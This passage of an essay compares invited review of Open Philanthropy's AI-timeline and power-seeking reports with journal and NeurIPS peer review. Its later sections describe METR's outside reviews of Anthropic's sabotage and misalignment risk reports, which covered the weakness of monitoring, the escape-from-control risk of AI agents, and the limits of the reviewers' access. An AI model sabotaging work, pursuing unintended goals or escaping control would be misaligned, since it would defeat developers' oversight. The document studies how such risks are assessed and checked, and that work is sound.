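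Yudkowsky's own forecasts are harder to judge because he made them half in jest. In 2017 he bet at even odds that AI would kill everyone by 2030, and in December 2022 he wrote that children conceived then might have a fair chance of living to see kindergarten. A commenter took these to imply a median of 2028 to 2030 and suggested that Yudkowsky's forecast would prove closer than Cotra's if AI able to kill everyone and run the economy arrives before 2037. Yudkowsky answered that saying "I don't know" is better than publishing wrong numbers. That may be better for the writer, but Crox could find the mistake in Cotra's model only because Cotra had published every input.

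The last part of the dispute was about the timing of Davidson's report. It gave earlier dates than Cotra's, but came out two months after ChatGPT had made such dates respectable, so a cynic might suspect the foundation of holding it back until then. Shah doubted this, since a large organisation would need more than two months to notice the change in mood, revise its strategy and polish a long report. He added that such investigations usually ended with a slow round of expert review. An engineer who had worked on the model confirmed that Davidson had its basic structure in a spreadsheet by December 2021, and that the report was essentially finished well before ChatGPT was released.

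This is strong evidence against the cynical explanation, but the delay also had a drawback. For about thirteen months, critics such as Alexander and Lin argued in public over Cotra's 2020 model while Davidson had an unpublished successor that gave earlier dates. He spent that time adding features, answering feedback and testing the results, so review caused only part of the delay. Publishing a rough draft in early 2022 would have let many more people look for mistakes.

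## Invited review compared with journal peer review and outside audits

The invited reviewers of the timelines reports did not stop a badly wrong rate of algorithmic progress from reaching readers. A journal's referees might have stopped it, but experiments on peer review suggest that referees can't be relied on to do so.

### What referees catch

In a trial published in 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues planted nine major and five minor errors in medical papers and sent them to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal. Between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each of three papers, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article on the failings of peer review. On average they spotted only 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine major errors. The task should have been easier than judging a forecast, because the papers reported randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides who gets which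 treatment. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* says such papers have special requirements for reviewers to check.

Editors usually ask more than one person to review a paper. A reviewer who finds 2.6 out of nine errors on average has about a 29% chance of noticing each one. If all errors were equally hard to spot and reviewers noticed them independently, three reviewers would find about six of the nine. Eight reviewers, the number whose comments Davidson published, would find more than eight. But some errors are much harder to see than others, and people with similar training tend to miss the same ones.

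Training reviewers doesn't seem to help much. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect on the quality of their reviews, though the results varied enough that a modest benefit is possible. In the one trial that measured time, reviewers spent about two hours on a paper, with or without training. Paul Gaggl spent about seven hours on Davidson's growth report, but the report had about 30 pages of main text and far more in appendices.

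### Would another committee have agreed?

In machine learning, conferences handle much of the peer review that journals handle in other fields. NeurIPS, one of the most prestigious, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as the conference's chairs in 2014 and re-examined it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports on a larger experiment in 2021, in which the committees did not know that anyone else was judging the same papers.

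| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| The same figure if committees accepted papers at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | about 50% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The 2021 figures slightly overstate how often the committees agreed, because 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews count as agreements. The committees disagreed on 26.6% of the remaining papers.

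Acceptance is still evidence of quality. In 2021 a paper that one committee accepted had a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15% for a paper that the first committee did not accept. The second committee also helped catch some serious mistakes. The conference rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because it considered a flaw in each to be fatal. In two more cases the committees could not agree whether a flaw was fatal.

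Committees agreed least about which papers were best. One NeurIPS committee picked out 29 papers for talks or special mention and the other picked out 25, with three in common. Cortes and Lawrence found a similar weakness when they followed the 2014 papers for seven years. Reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with later citations among 414 accepted papers, but higher scores did go with more citations among 680 rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere. They concluded that the process had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

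Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but the result suggests that journal review of the worldview reports would probably have kept out a careless one. Carlsmith's and Davidson's harshest reviewers thought their reports careful, and a journal's decision on work of that standard would have depended heavily on which reviewers the editor chose. About half of a typical reviewer's score in 2014 reflected an opinion that other reviewers did not share. An editor who sent Carlsmith's report to David Thorstad and David Wallace would have received very different advice from one who sent it to Nate Soares and Daniel Kokotajlo.

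Even complete agreement would not have shown that the decision was right. Cortes and Lawrence imagined two committees that both choose papers by counting references, and so always agree but are often wrong.

### Who reviewed the three main reports

The foundation's choice of reviewers mattered for the same reason. The table covers everyone who signed a published review of the growth and power-seeking reports. Of the reviewers of Cotra's draft, it includes only the three whose criticisms appear above: David Roodman, Jennifer Lin and Marius Hobbhahn.

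| Report | Reviewers counted | Fields | Worked for the foundation or an organisation it funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 3 | Statistical modelling, AI | Roodman |
| Explosive growth | 8 | Six economists, one AI governance researcher, one other (Aschenbrenner) | Garfinkel, Trammell |
| Power-seeking AI | 10 | Four philosophers, six people who mostly worked on AI risk or forecasting | Garfinkel, Soares, Tarsney, Thorstad |

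Ben Garfinkel and Leopold Aschenbrenner each reviewed two reports, so the table describes 19 people. At least six had a known financial tie to the foundation. Roodman worked for it, and Soares led an institute it supported. Garfinkel worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, while Christian Tarsney, Thorstad and Philip Trammell worked at the university's Global Priorities Institute. The foundation funded both Oxford institutes.

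Carlsmith had ties to the same institutions. In his CV, he lists a doctoral scholarship from the Future of Humanity Institute and a talk on his report at the Global Priorities Institute in May 2021, a month after he released it.

The ties don't seem to have pushed the reviewers towards alarm. Four reviewers of the power-seeking report had a known tie, and all but Soares gave estimates below Carlsmith's 5%. The median estimate among the other six named reviewers was about 10%. Thorstad and Tarsney's academic careers did not depend on AI being dangerous, which may have mattered more to them than who funded their institute.

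Profession made a larger difference. The median estimate was just under 3% among the four philosophers and about 20% among the other six named reviewers. The foundation could therefore have changed the panel's median by a factor of several by inviting more of one group and fewer of the other, without anyone acting in bad faith. The groups are too small to show that philosophers in general would be more sceptical.

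A tally like this can't show whether a particular reviewer held back. It also leaves out the two anonymous reviewers of Carlsmith's report and anyone who declined an invitation. Those who declined may have had the least patience for the subject.

### The case for invited review

Few journals would print a report of several hundred pages, and an author who cut it into articles would lose much of the argument that connects them. Invited review let the foundation publish the whole report and combine reviewers whom a single journal would seldom bring together. Davidson's reviewers included a researcher who studied AI policy and people who had built the growth models he used. He also thanks someone for reviewing his code, which an economist asked about the argument might well have skipped.

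Speed is a weaker argument for invited review. In 2021 NeurIPS judged more than 9,000 submissions in four months, while the worldview team usually spent over a year on one investigation. Journals in economics and philosophy can take much longer than a conference, but the reports were less urgent than a test of a newly released model.

Publishing the reviews did more for readers than a journal's acceptance would have. NeurIPS releases the reviews of papers it accepts, but keeps those of rejected papers private unless the authors agree to release them. Many journals publish neither. If an economics journal had accepted Davidson's report, outsiders would have learned from the acceptance that an editor thought it worth printing, but not that Dietrich Vollrath put the chance of explosive growth at about 0%, or which of Benjamin Jones's objections Davidson had accepted. These details were more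 useful than a verdict because the reports ended in probabilities on which experts differed enormously.

Most of the foundation's reviewers also signed their names. Referees at NeurIPS stay anonymous and do not know whose paper they are reading, which protects junior reviewers who criticise senior researchers and makes it harder to favour a friend. Named reviewers risk more by being harsh, but a careless review can also damage their reputation.

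### Thorstad's criticism

Thorstad contrasts peer-reviewed journals with the blog posts, podcasts and foundation reports in which effective altruists often present their research. He argues that much of this work gets no vetting. When someone commissions reviews, he says, the reviewers often have no doctorate and few publications, share the movement's outlook and can't make the author change anything.

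Thorstad's description of the reviewers' credentials doesn't fit the growth report, since most of its reviewers were economists. It fits the power-seeking report better, though four of the ten named reviewers, including Thorstad, were professional philosophers. A doctorate would not necessarily have improved the others' reviews, because no university department trains people to forecast an AI system's goals. Garfinkel and Soares made some of the most detailed objections to Carlsmith.

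Thorstad is right that invited reviewers lacked the power to force changes. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he asked what happens when reviews are negative. He recalled that some of the academic reviews Open Philanthropy commissioned were unenthusiastic and that it did not always act on them. For example, Carlsmith did not change his premises or probabilities in response to Thorstad's request for a more positive argument that AI systems would seek power.

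In 2023 Thorstad made the objection more precise. He wrote that more power would help almost any agent get what it wants, including a toddler or a toad. But it doesn't follow that a toad is disposed to take power from humanity. Carlsmith therefore had to show that an AI would actually try to take power, not just that power would be useful to it. This is a serious gap, as Carlsmith later partly conceded, and an editor who agreed with Thorstad could have held the report back until Carlsmith filled it.

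An editor might also have held it back for years over an objection that turned out to be mistaken. Giving reviewers a veto makes it more important who they are, and the foundation would still have chosen them. An independent editor would help more than a veto alone. Davidson's acknowledgements show that his report was far from having one. Holden Karnofsky had prompted the investigation, and Cotra, whose dates it set out to test, gave "extensive guidance and support throughout".

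Thorstad also complains that academics are less likely to come across a report on a foundation's website than an article in their own field. When they do find such a report, they may classify it separately from academic work. In his paper on power-seeking theorems, Thorstad himself lists Carlsmith's and Cotra's reports as policy reports, apart from the academic papers that make a similar case.

Someone writing a grant proposal said on the Effective Altruism Forum that about half of the proposal's citations would be to blog posts, and saw this as a disadvantage. The same person noted that journals and funders often find reviewers through a paper's citations or a literature search. If the people who know a subject best publish only on forums, editors won't find them, and submitting the next paper to a journal becomes less useful. Carlsmith presented his argument to some academic audiences,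 including at a Harvard lecture series in March 2022, but talks don't give later readers a record of objections.

### Between a report and an article

An author who wants academic readers can start by posting a report to arXiv, an online archive where researchers share papers before peer review. Carlsmith did this in June 2022, 14 months after releasing his draft. Posting there gave the report a permanent address and made it easier to cite, but it didn't add any review, because arXiv screens submissions without assessing their arguments in depth.

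Oxford University Press published a shortened version of the report in 2025 as "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI", a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*. The editors of an academic book can refuse a chapter or insist on revisions, which none of the foundation's reviewers could do.

The volume's three editors were Hilary Greaves, Jacob Barrett and Thorstad. Greaves already knew Carlsmith and his work, having supervised the doctorate he finished in 2023. Thorstad had given Carlsmith's argument the lowest probability of any reviewer. His role as editor is good evidence that a determined critic thought the argument deserved a place in an academic book, though it is not evidence that he had come to believe it. Editors of such volumes also tend to invite contributors, so acceptance is a weaker sign of quality than it would be at a journal that rejects most papers.

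The chapter is probably easier for a philosopher to cite than the report. The report is still the better source for finding where the argument is weakest, because its twelve reviews are public and it has more room for objections. The chapter came out four years after the report. By then, many people had already used the 5% figure, and Carlsmith had abandoned it.

The Unjournal, a nonprofit, tries to keep the advantages of a journal without the wait. It pays experts to evaluate research that is already public and posts their evaluations publicly. It doesn't publish the research, so authors can still send the same work to a journal. For a worldview report, this would address Thorstad's worry about who picks the reviewers, since neither the author nor the funder would. But no one could block a bad report, and readers might rely on it before the evaluations appeared. Paying evaluators would help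 with long reports, because few experts will read several hundred pages closely for free.

### Outside reviews of an AI company

Some of the people behind the worldview reports later took up similar work at Anthropic. Carlsmith joined the company in November 2025. Karnofsky was already there, and in October he had co-written its first attempt at a report on whether its own AI systems might cause a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk from misaligned models acting on their own to be very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic released it with two reviews, one by its own employees and one by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do.

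A review of this kind needs access to evidence as well as expertise. Vollrath could judge Davidson's report without special access because the growth models and historical data were public. But much of the evidence about an unreleased model or a company's security exists only inside the company. For the pilot, METR (2025) read unredacted drafts and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. For that review, it saw five passages that were missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

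METR's next review shows what a critical reader with access can find. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, partly based on a survey of how its staff used them. METR (2026) pointed out in May that the survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report, including METR's own tests, and it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

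METR posted two versions of that review, one of the report as METR first received it and one that took account of Anthropic's planned corrections, so readers could see what the criticism had changed. Readers of Davidson's report could not make that comparison because the foundation published only the finished version.

### The October 2026 review

On 20 October 2026 METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. Misalignment means AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from this was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards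 and its attempts to train the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

Carlsmith's reviewers had mostly praised his reasoning but rejected his probability estimate. METR instead accepted Anthropic's conclusion but found much of the case for it inadequate. A reader who learns only that METR agreed will miss these criticisms, which are the more useful part of the review. If the models are safe mainly because their capabilities are low, the conclusion will stop holding as they improve.

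Anthropic engaged the reviewers and had the right to veto their review or remove any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes after hearing from the company but did not alter their conclusions. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Still, examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than a reviewer would conclude from the public text alone.

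METR had already shown that a review did not have to give companies a veto over publication. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes METR's pilot assessment of the risk of AI agents escaping control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of the four companies had the right to approve publication, though METR cautioned that it had not designed the pilot to hold companies robustly to account.

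### Reviewers inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The arrangement began the following month. Akinai (2026) reported for a Japanese news site that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic gave up its veto over their published analysis.

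In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) responded to Amodei's promise by arguing that METR was not a meaningful check, because it had too few staff, Anthropic could withdraw any authority it granted, and METR was not independent enough. METR had itself disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. By comparison, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

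Gyges is right that the comparison with banks fails on authority, because a bank supervisor has legal powers and METR has only Anthropic's promise. The social ties resemble those around the worldview reports, and Carlsmith gave talks at Constellation in 2025. But METR's reviews were sharper than its critics might expect from friends of the company. METR told readers in May that Anthropic had misreported its own survey, and in October that Anthropic's safeguards deserved little of the credit.

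The first results of the new arrangement appeared on 5 November in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but it thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a level of capability meant to give notice before the risk becomes serious. METR had seen a private version of the risk report and much other internal data.

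| | NeurIPS, 2021 | Open Philanthropy's reviews | METR, 20 October 2026 | METR, 5 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the reviewers? | Conference officers | The author or the foundation | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Could the reviewers block the work? | Yes, with their committee | No | No | No |
| Could the author's side block the review? | Only its publication, if the paper failed | Yes, by not publishing it | Yes | No, but it could remove confidential material |
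| What did the reviewers see? | The paper, without the authors' names | A draft or the final report | Anthropic's internal report | The internal report and extensive private data |

Greater access made METR better informed but left readers more dependent on its judgment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

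Anyone who doubted Davidson's report could read Vollrath's objections, look up the same growth models and decide who had the better case. Sceptics of METR's November assessment can't examine most of the evidence themselves or ask another expert to, although they know that the experts who saw it were unsure how to read it.
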